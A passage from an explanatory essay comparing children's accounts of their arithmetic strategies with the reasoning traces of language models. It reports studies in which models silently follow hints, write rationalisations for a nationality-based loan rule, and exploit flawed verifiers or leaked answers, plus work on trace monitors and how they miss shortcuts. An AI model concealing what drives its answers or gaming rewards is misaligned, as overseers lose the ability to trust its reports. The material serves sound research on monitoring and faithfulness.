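| Say the first number if the other two cancel, otherwise calculate | 18 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| Correct answer | 18 | 16 | 18 | 28 |

In a blocked session, all three rules give the right answer to all 20 problems. A child doesn't need to look at the signs, or even check that the last two numbers are equal. In a mixed session, the first rule fails on half the problems, so the child has a reason to compare the numbers before she answers. But the second rule still works, because none of the practice problems has two equal numbers that don't cancel. The second and third rules give different answers only on a problem like 18 + 5 + 5.

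A wrong answer of 18 to that problem doesn't show whether a child was following the first rule or the second. It may also have been a slip by a child who understood the principle but answered quickly. The blocked group used the direct method more in general, so they had more opportunities for such slips. The transfer problems do establish that practising only problems that cancel made children apply the method too widely, even though that practice had helped them discover it sooner.

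A child's report would probably not have revealed this. "I just said the first number because the fives are the same" is a true account of how she solved 18 + 5 − 5. It fits both the second rule and the third, because she has no reason to mention the signs if they have never mattered. People describe the steps they took but often leave out the conditions that would have led them to do something else. A researcher has to change the problem to find those conditions.

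### Gestures that don't match what a child says

Children also show knowledge with their hands that they leave out of their speech. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) describe a child explaining her answers in a conservation task, which tests whether children understand that pouring water into a different container doesn't change the amount. She said "this one's taller than that one" while holding her palms upright to show the narrow width of the glass and then the larger width of the dish. Psychologists call this a gesture–speech mismatch. What a child conveys in such a gesture often appears nowhere in her speech, so a researcher who read only a transcript of this child's words would conclude that she had not noticed the widths.

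Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998), in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*, used equations with a gap, such as 4 + 5 + 7 = __ + 7. The correct answer is 9, but many nine- and ten-year-olds add the numbers before the equals sign and write 16, or add all four numbers and write 23. If a child says "I added the 4 and the 5 and the 7" and points to those three numbers on the left, her gesture matches her speech. If she also points to the 7 on the right, the researchers code a mismatch, because she is describing the method that gives 16 while pointing to all the numbers used in the one that gives 23.

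They studied 51 fourth graders who had got every problem wrong on a first test. One group then solved four more problems with the equals sign printed in red, and the experimenter told them to notice where it was. A second group saw the red sign but got no such instruction, and a third saw ordinary equations. None of the children were told whether their answers were right. On the next test, more children in the first group expressed a new strategy only in gesture, while the groups did not differ systematically in how many new strategies they put into words. The gestures showed that the children's thinking had changed, but almost all the new strategies were wrong.

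Mismatches seem to identify children who are ready to improve. For both conservation problems and equations of this kind, children who produce many mismatches benefit more from teaching than children who produce few. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993) interpret a mismatch as a sign of a transitional state, in which a child is moving from one systematic understanding of a problem to a better one. They add that adults produce mismatches too.

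Still, a gesture is weak evidence of how a child reached a particular answer. Alibali and colleagues suggest that children consider the strategies they convey only in gesture but do not use them to solve the problem. On the *A* + *B* − *B* problems, by contrast, children got the answer with the method they left out of their reports, not the one they described. For the child who pointed to all four numbers, the answer she wrote in the gap can help show which method she used. If she wrote 16, she probably used the method she described, and her gesture shows that she had at least noticed the other 7. If she wrote 23, she probably added all four numbers, as her gesture suggested.

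## What a model's written reasoning and explanations reveal

A child can describe her method while she works or after she finishes, and a reasoning model can produce rough equivalents of both reports. It writes its reasoning trace before the answer, like a child thinking aloud. If someone then asks how it got the answer, it writes an explanation, which resembles the reports that Siegler collected after each problem. The model generates this explanation separately, as it would a reply to any other question, and nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever produced the answer.

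The trace differs from thinking aloud because the model can use it. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes down a carried 1 can look it up later. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes the trace as a tool for memory and planning. On this view, a trace is more like the small digits a child writes above the columns of a sum than her account of how she did it. A teacher can learn a lot from those digits, although the child wrote them to help herself.

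The other difference is training. A child may get a gold star for a right answer, but not normally for what she says about her method. RLVR reinforces the trace along with the answer, so wording that accompanies right answers can become more common whether or not it describes how the model reached them. A trace is called faithful if it gives a true account of what led to the answer, which is roughly what psychologists call veridicality. Pavel Izmailov, a professor at New York University who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of current training methods encouraging faithful traces are "not very high".

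### Counting how often a trace mentions a hint

Faithfulness is hard to measure when nobody knows what led to an answer, so researchers add a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model first chose B and now chooses C, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers then check whether the trace acknowledges the hint, usually by having another model read it. If a hint changes 50 answers and 20 of the traces for those answers acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

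Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training on outcome rewards raised the rates a little, but they then levelled off. When the team instead rewarded models for following the hints, the models learned to follow them but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

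Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and his own wording of the six hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, and larger models were not reliably more faithful.

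| What the hint claims | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Among the others, models most often acknowledged using hints that involved breaking rules, and least often acknowledged deferring to an expert or to their own supposed earlier choice. This suggests that written reasoning is more useful for catching cheating than the overall average implies. However, a stolen answer key is unusual in a prompt, and a model may mention it because the prompt looks like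 a test.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace relied on the hint. Young's second method first searched for certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and accepted any match. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for the professor's hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models evidently almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not find that they had presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. A model that mentions the hint but claims to have reached the answer independently has still given a false report if it used the hint.

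Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had reported. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. A single percentage therefore poorly describes how truthful a model's traces are, and comparisons between models are more useful when the hints and the judge stay the same.

Chance can distort the measured rate of unfaithful traces, as it can distort tests for copied answers. Suppose a model changes its answer 12% of the time when asked the same question again, and its new answers are spread evenly over the three other options. It will then switch to the hinted option by chance on 4% of questions. If it switches to the hinted option on 20% of questions when given the hint, a fifth of those switches had nothing to do with the hint. A truthful trace would not name the hint as a reason for them, but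 the test would count it as unfaithful. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving the model two prompts whose hints point to different wrong options. The model counts as influenced only if it follows both hints, which seldom happens by chance.

A model's final response usually reveals less than its trace, so a user who sees only the response will miss many influences that the trace would have shown. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that were influenced by hints. In 55.4% of cases, the trace mentioned the hint and the response did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5% of cases. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as systematic suppression, but the response may omit the hint simply because someone who asks a multiple-choice question has asked for an answer,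 and a short reply leaves out most of the trace.

The hint test also can't show whether the trace helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, showed that a hint the trace never mentions can still change the answer by changing the trace. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead the model to look harder for arguments for C and then choose C because of them. The trace would then have helped produce the answer without revealing that the hint had influenced it.

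### A rule that a model learned but did not state

An experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025) shows how this can happen during training. Researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model short descriptions of invented loan applicants, including their age, sex, nationality, education, job, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to judge whether each applicant was likely to repay a $5,000 loan, write out its reasoning, and recommend approval or rejection. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with small additional rewards for the right format.

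The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it repeated the applicant's details.

The reasons it did give changed to suit the recommendation. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old man earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355, and only his nationality differed. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and noted that his loan was small compared with his income. It described the same deficit as a sign of financial strain for the American, and the same loan as a significant portion of his income. Each trace seems reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when the two are compared. The traces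 were therefore more revealing as responses to a paired test than as reports of the model's reasoning.

To test whether the written reasoning affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and kept the trace as it was. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas all of them should have flipped if they had depended only on the prompt. The recommendations depended mostly on the written arguments, even though nationality had determined which arguments the model wrote.

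A reader of the study suggested that the model had chosen its recommendation before writing anything and then used the trace as a convenient record of that decision, and the researchers agreed that this was a good description. When they changed the nationality and let the model add to the old trace, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. In some cases, the model added a sentence that reversed its earlier argument. The trace can therefore affect the answer even if it is a rationalisation.

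Nothing corrected the traces because an outcome reward depends only on the final recommendation. A response that approves a Canadian because he is Canadian earns the same reward as one that approves him because he has a steady job. The second kind was already common before training and the first was not, so training had plenty of the second to reinforce. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they tried other rules, based on sex, age, education, job or net income. Training made traces that used the relevant attribute somewhat more common if they had tended to end in the rewarded recommendation before training, and rarer if they had tended to end in the other one. Both changes were small compared with the change in the recommendations themselves.

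One of these rules shows that a trace can name the right attribute without revealing how the model uses it. The researchers rewarded the model for approving applicants who spent more than they earned and rejecting those who did not. The trained model wrote about net income constantly. It dismissed a surplus of $90 a year as too small to support more debt, but it described a deficit of $940 as not significant. A judge who reads either trace will correctly say that it uses net income but won't learn that the model prefers applicants with a deficit. Similarly, a child who says "the fives are the same" names a feature she really used but doesn't reveal what she would do if the signs changed.

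The researchers describe their study as preliminary. They tested only one model. Its developers had already trained it to be a well-behaved assistant, which may have made it reluctant to cite nationality or sex. The prompt also asked about repayment, which made nationality an odd reason to give. The rule was simple enough for the model to apply without writing anything down.

### Training a model to acknowledge its shortcuts

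If models rarely disclose shortcuts in their traces because training has few such disclosures to reinforce, developers could supply examples before that training. Turpin and colleagues call this verbalization fine-tuning. They found questions on which a hint had changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but the trace didn't acknowledge the hint's influence. For each question, they had another model minimally edit the trace Llama had written without the hint, so that it explicitly followed the hint. They then trained the Llama model to imitate the edited traces.

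Next they trained it with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, the prompt contained a hint to a wrong option, and the model earned the reward only by choosing that option. They used seven kinds of hint, two of which had appeared in the edited traces. The results below are averages for the other five, so they measure whether the habit of admitting an influence carried over to new kinds of hint.

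The model originally acknowledged these hints in 8% of the cases where they influenced it. This rose to 43% after it imitated the edited traces and to 94% after the reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers gave the same faulty reward to a model with no preparation and to one they had first trained to ignore hints.

| Preparation before the faulty reward | Follows the hint | Acknowledges it | Follows it silently |
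|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of all responses that are shortcuts without an admission:

silent shortcuts = (share that follow the hint) × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

All three models learned the shortcut almost perfectly, so verbalization fine-tuning does not stop a model from taking a shortcut, but it does make the shortcut much easier to notice. Training the model to ignore hints gave the worst result, because the faulty reward undid that training and left a model that followed the hints without mentioning them.

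Admissions rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning, even though silent responses were still slightly more common when it began. If both kinds had been equally successful, training should not have favoured admissions. They may have been more successful because when the model openly decides to follow the professor, it nearly always gives the professor's answer, whereas when it tries to argue for that answer, it sometimes reaches a different one. Another possibility is that the two familiar hints helped, because they were also part of the reinforcement learning and the model admitted to following them almost every time.

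A model could also score well by always saying it used the hint, so a high admission rate is useful only if the model makes few false admissions. The experiment covered only one small model and hints that are easy to put into words. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a model will find has to hope that it will also admit to using less obvious ones.

### A wrong account of addition

Earlier training may have discouraged the loan model from mentioning nationality, but that explanation doesn't apply to ordinary addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit exactly. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second determines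 that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately, without such guidance.

This explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, because anyone who went to school could have guessed it. It fits Ericsson and Simon's account less well. A child who carries a 1 has to keep it in mind for a moment, so her report of carrying deserves some trust. The model gives the same detailed report without carrying the 1, so detail is much weaker evidence of truth in a model's explanation than in a child's.

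Anthropic's methods capture only part of what happens inside the model, and the researchers warn that some of what they see may be a product of their tools. But their account fits what Nikankin's and Kantamneni's teams found, which is that other language models also add by combining partial information about the answer. The model also gave its explanation after it had answered. If it had written the sum in columns in its trace, the schoolbook description could have been true of the written steps.

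The same study found both true and invented reasoning in the text Claude wrote before an answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

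### When the task is too hard to do silently

All the hints so far are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can write C without reasoning in the trace. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains most of the failures. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning has to appear in the trace, where an observer can read it.

METR tested this idea with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers they were unlikely to guess. Each prompt contained a clue, and a correct answer almost certainly came from it because the models were so unlikely to succeed otherwise. Some clues simply stated the answer. Others had to be decoded, such as an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR measured how often each model could decode each clue without a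 reasoning trace, and counted the clue as requiring a trace if the model's chance of decoding it without one was 1% or less.

Among 21,272 responses in which the model needed its trace to use the clue, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. This low count depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of decoding it. For a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", METR would accept a trace in which the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7, because the trace shows the calculation even though it gives a false source for it. When METR required the model to state in its trace that it had used a clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues.

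The relaxed definition is often good enough for detecting shortcuts. METR gave a second model the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well when the clue was easy, probably because a trace with no working solution to a very hard problem looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue. The trace-reading monitor in Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, often missed copied answers. Their problems were easier, so a convincing derivation was easier to write. METR also had to use a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made the models more likely to discuss the clues in their traces.

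Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, made a similar comparison with 11 newer models. Simple hints named a wrong option directly, while complex hints encoded it in a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which stands for C. All the models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points. However, outsiders see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may omit some mentions of the hints.

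Dhoot points out that models may follow complex hints less often because they can't decode them or don't try. A low rate of silent following therefore doesn't by itself mean that the traces are truthful. But when models did follow a complex hint, they usually wrote out the decoding. They did so even for hints they could have decoded silently, and no combination of model and hint had a concealment rate above 30%. So difficulty can't be the only reason models show their work. If showing work is partly a habit, it may not last. Penalising what a trace says can also make the trace less informative.

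Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed their traces to decode a hint that involved multiplying two large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a finding that one model's traces are informative on some task may not hold for its successor.

### Influences that a necessary trace leaves out

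A model that needs its reasoning trace to reach an answer may not need to write down everything that affects that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to diagnose thyroid conditions from up to 22 details about each patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so it could not have settled on that diagnosis first and justified it afterwards.

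They then deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and sampled 1,000 new traces. If *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and *p*₀ the share without it, then the detail influenced at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, sex contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. The calculation doesn't identify which ones, so it can only be used to assess the traces as a group. If fewer than a fifth of the traces behind those correct answers use the patient's sex as a reason, some of them must have left it out.

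On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a record of a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. These averages cover only results where deleting the detail lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The reasoning traces almost never gave either detail as a reason. Bürger and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with their automatic judge that the traces had not used these details.

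The researchers tested whether the model reasoned through the laboratory results in its trace and considered the patient's sex only when it wrote the diagnosis. They took traces written without the detail and found the point at which the model's answer settled. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the trace up to that point unchanged, and made the model answer. The patient's sex now had only about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine query about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changes in the trace, as in the loan experiment, even though the model did not name the cause there.

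These results are compatible with METR's. A model that has to solve a brainteaser to use a clue must spend several steps on the clue, and those steps are easy to see in its trace. A patient's sex can influence many small judgments about other things, such as how seriously to take a test result, without ever needing its own step. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when the influence takes many consecutive steps to process, but they have not tested this. Their models had at most 31 billion parameters. Their results show that traces omit real influences, but not that models hide bad ones, because a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis.

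Outcome rewards encourage many shortcuts that take no written steps, such as copying a leaked number, choosing a multiple of five or approving every Canadian applicant. A model can therefore earn the reward without mentioning the shortcut in its trace. Reading traces works better for elaborate shortcuts. *Do models say what they learn?* recounts a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that advanced models that learned to exploit weaknesses in coding tasks usually stated explicitly what they were doing.

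## Following a strategy while it is being learned

In a microgenetic study, researchers observe the same solver trial by trial while a new strategy is appearing. This can show when and how a child changes her method, whereas testing her in September and again in June may show only that she changed it. Siegler and Stern's experiment with problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 was microgenetic. An earlier and better-known study, which Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins published as a book in 1989, followed young children as they discovered counting on.

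Siegler and Jenkins chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count on. According to Siegler, who described the study while it was still running, the children solved seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. After each problem, the researchers asked the child how she had solved it and compared her account with a video recording. Seven of the nine children discovered counting on, some in the first five sessions and others after the 25th. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) gives slightly different figures, taken from the finished book: eight children were interviewed weekly for 11 weeks, and seven discovered the strategy.

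Nobody had taught them to count on. At school they had learned to solve 2 + 3 by counting "1, 2" on one hand, "1, 2, 3" on the other, and then all five fingers from the beginning. All eight children first found a partial improvement: they carried on counting from one hand to the other, so they counted each finger only once.

The daily records are evidence against a common claim in theories of learning, that people invent a new method when the old one gets them stuck. Children took longer than usual on the problem where they first used counting on and on the ones just before it, but they weren't making unusually many mistakes, and some had already solved the same problem the old way.

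Some children counted aloud from the larger number but then said they had started from one. This is more direct evidence of a false report than a short solution time, because the researchers could hear the count. Jones and VanLehn also report that children who seemed aware that they had discovered counting from the larger number later used this method in about 60% of the trials where they counted at all, compared with less than 10% for the others. Being able to describe a method may help a child use it again. Alternatively, the children who understood the method better may have been both more aware of it and more eager to use it.

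Later in the study, the researchers introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are very hard to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, counting on rose from 15% to 65% of the trials where children counted, and it stayed common when easier problems such as 7 + 4 returned. Siegler's early report says that the hard problems also helped children discover the strategy. Jones and VanLehn disagree and say that no child first counted on with such a problem, although the list of first uses they quote includes 1 + 24. The study is therefore good evidence that hard problems spread a strategy children already have, but poor evidence that they trigger its discovery.

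### Why strategies rise and fall

Children who discover a better strategy keep using the old one for a while. In Siegler's "overlapping waves" account, a child uses several strategies at any age, and each becomes more common and then less common as others overtake it.

His computer simulations show how a simple rule could produce these waves. The simulated child chooses strategy *s* with probability

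P(*s*) = strength of *s* / total strength of all strategies

In the simulation, a strategy's strength grows with its past speed and accuracy, both on the current problem and on problems in general. If the problem is new to the simulation, strength depends only on the general record. A new strategy has no record, so it gets temporary "novelty points" that allow the simulation to use it.

The table gives an invented example, with strengths in brackets.

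| Stage | Counting from one | Counting on | Remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on is new | 40% (4) | 20% (2) | 40% (4) |
| Counting on has succeeded often | 25% (4) | 50% (8) | 25% (4) |
| The child knows many sums by heart | 12.5% (4) | 25% (8) | 62.5% (20) |

The child's use of counting on rises from 20% to 50% and then falls to 25%, although the strategy's strength never falls. Its use falls because she gets better at remembering, but a researcher who saw only the last two rows might think she had become worse at counting on.

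### Rejecting a strategy before trying it

The first simulations could choose between existing strategies but could not invent new ones. A 1998 version examines the steps it has just used, deletes any that repeat work, and keeps an order of steps that has worked well. Siegler explains that these changes produce useful new strategies but also bad ones, such as counting the first number twice.

The simulation therefore has a filter, which Siegler calls a goal sketch. It checks whether a proposed strategy represents both numbers and includes both in the total. If not, the simulation discards the strategy without trying it. Siegler added the filter because the children in the 1989 study invented several valid strategies and no invalid ones. In another experiment, five-year-olds could judge whether an unfamiliar strategy made sense.

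Checking answers is not always a good substitute for following the strategy itself. Counting the first number twice gives the right answer to 3 + 3, so a child who practised only problems that add a number to itself would get every answer right this way.

Jones and VanLehn doubt that a filter is necessary. Their simulation, GIPS, has no knowledge of the principles of addition, and they compare its starting strategy to a song that has to be sung the right way. GIPS avoids bad strategies because it gets feedback when it goes wrong. The children got similar feedback, since the researchers told them whether each answer was right and gave them a gold star if it was.

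But GIPS tries steps that would produce wrong answers, whereas the children apparently never tried an invalid strategy. It also prompts its user to say whether an individual step has worked, which is more information than a gold star gives. GIPS shows that feedback can be enough to learn valid strategies, but the filter better explains why the children didn't try invalid ones.

A later simulation by Siegler and Roberto Araya shows that an observer can count too many strategies. The simulation has only two mechanisms, calculating the answer and using the direct method, but it produces all five strategies that Siegler and Stern had distinguished on problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. If the direct method interrupts the calculation late, the simulated child appears to add first and then cancel. If it interrupts earlier, she appears to start adding and then stop. If it comes first, she just says "18".

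The simulated child can describe a strategy only when

number of uses × average time per use

exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, she can describe a 12-second calculation after using it once, but a 2-second method only after six uses. In 50 runs, the simulation used the direct method without reporting it on 60% of the three trials before its first report, compared with 80% for children in the same condition. Siegler and Araya built the simulation to reproduce these data, so the match shows that two mechanisms are enough, not that children have only two.

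### What an outcome reward leaves out

RLVR resembles Siegler's choice rule because both make a strategy more likely after it succeeds. In his simulations, speed also makes a strategy more likely, while a plain outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, come closest to reproducing children's strategy choice in a language model. Each of their problems included a list of operations. In half of the problems, the model had to find the result from the starting number, and in the other half it had to find the starting number from the result. The researchers taught copies of a small Qwen2.5 model to work through the operations forwards, backwards, or either way at random, and then trained each copy with outcome rewards on longer problems.

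| Strategies taught | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to use each where it works best, much as children use counting on more for 9 + 1 than for 5 + 5. It improved more slowly at carrying out the strategies. The models that knew only one strategy never discovered the other, and on problems unsuited to their strategy they did little better than guessing among the 11 possible answers.

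The other difference is that a verifier that checks only the outcome has no equivalent of the goal sketch. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task that let them see the consequences. A small model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It earned the reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended on the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules. The researchers checked every step but didn't use the results in training.

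At first, the model's successful solutions mostly applied one rule at a time. Later it began to combine several rules into one valid step, and by about iteration 12,500 these combined steps were more common than single-rule steps. Many of the problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's token limit, so, like 24 + 3, they made the old strategy impractical. Before the reward training, the model had solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each.

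The model also made few invalid steps, although the reward did not penalize them. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithm compares answers to the same problem. If half of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. An invalid step that appears in two right answers and six wrong ones then has a total advantage of 2 − 6 = −4, so training discourages it. A model trained only to imitate its own successful answers would learn the step from the two right ones. When the researchers trained a model this way, it produced many more invalid steps.

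Comparing successes with failures therefore does some of what the filter does, but only for steps that usually lead to wrong answers. If the invalid step appeared in six right answers and two wrong ones, the total would be +4 and training would encourage it. Copying a leaked answer is an invalid step that usually succeeds, and so was listing the trains in Helff and colleagues' training run with the weak verifier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in small models trained on puzzles, reinforcement learning more often brought out previously absent correct moves when the puzzles were harder, but it also more often reinforced wrong ones.

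### Updates that change everything at once

In Siegler's simulations, a success with the counting-on strategy strengthens that strategy and leaves the records of other strategies unchanged. A language model has no separate record for each strategy. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything, so a reward on one kind of problem can change how it solves another.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simplified mathematical model. If training multiplies a strategy's probability on one problem by *r*, it multiplies the strategy's weight on another problem by *r*^*c*, where *c* measures how similarly the language model represents the two problems. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

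Suppose that training raises the model's use of strategy A on maths problems from 20% to 80% and lowers its use of strategy B from 80% to 20%. Suppose also that the model used each strategy on half of planning problems before training, and that *c* is 0.5. For planning, A's weight becomes 0.5 × √4 = 1 and B's becomes 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25, so the model now uses A on 80% of planning problems, even though it wasn't trained on any. This makes the model worse at planning if planning needs B.

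In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same maths problems both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This is compatible with their theory but doesn't test it closely. A child's learning can also spread to new problems, as Siegler's general record allows, but learning to add by counting on is unlikely to change how she spells.

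Researchers also have to compare one saved version of the model, or checkpoint, with the next, because a model doesn't discover a strategy on a single trial. Cheng and colleagues' models wrote 8,192 answers in each round before any training update, so the order of those answers doesn't reflect learning.

### What changes during training

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of being missing from 16 answers.

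In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on competition maths. They used 64 answers per problem and had another model judge whether each answer included the necessary steps and carried them out correctly. Training mainly made the models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already find. On the test set, it didn't enable them to solve any problem they couldn't solve before. Before training, one model's chance of success on a problem depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", a difference that should not matter.

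Abdulsalam and colleagues measured something different, which may be why their findings seem to conflict with these. A new combined step matters most when the old method cannot finish in time, and Qin and colleagues' problems set no such limit. All these models were also small, so we can infer little from the results about what the largest models can discover.

Models, like children, can produce a strategy long before they use it well. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and classified each answer by the structure of its formula. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a model soon produced most of the possible structures for five numbers at least once, but it took much longer to get them right at least 80% of the time. Formulas that split into two equal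 halves came first, and formulas such as A / (B − C/D), where the player must commit to dividing before working out the divisor, came last.

Changes in the written reasoning are harder to interpret. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces grew longer as models began to learn a task, then became shorter while accuracy stayed high. The researchers compare this to a person who no longer has to think about a skill she has mastered. The trained models also kept their accuracy when the researchers turned the reasoning off.

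A model that has found a shortcut could show the same pattern, since it also needs less reasoning, and a rising TRACE score is ambiguous in the same way. Singh and colleagues report that the proportion of correct traces fell while the proportion of correct answers rose. This may not indicate a shortcut, because they counted a trace as correct only if it skipped no steps, so a trace could be marked incorrect just for being short. Performance on other subjects also fell as the traces shrank, which suggests that the models were forgetting those subjects, not that their shorter reasoning was fragile in the subject they were trained on.

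Written checks can disappear too. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained a Qwen model on the same number game. The model first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one formula after another without comment until one worked. A researcher counting written checks would have recorded a decline, although the model was still rejecting formulas that missed the target.

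### Looking for a shortcut before it is common

Developers would like to detect a shortcut while it is still rare. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to do this with programming problems whose verifiers had deliberate flaws. One verifier skipped all its tests if the program contained a certain phrase. The researchers trained the model GPT-OSS-20b to imitate solutions that exploited such flaws, then tested checkpoints on kinds of flaws that were not in the training data. They used imitation instead of reinforcement learning because it was cheaper and more predictable.

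If a model exploits a flaw once in a million attempts, waiting for an example is expensive. EleutherAI used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. A second copy of the model, trained to exploit more often, wrote the opening words of a reasoning trace, and the model under study continued from there. If *p* is the probability that the model under study would have written that opening itself, and *q* is the probability that the second copy would, then

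estimated rate = average of (1 if the answer is an exploit, otherwise 0) × *p* / *q*

For instance, if every opening is 1,000 times less likely under the model being studied, and half of them lead to an exploit, the estimate is 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.05%.

The researchers compared these estimates with the rates they found by sampling the model many times without an opening.

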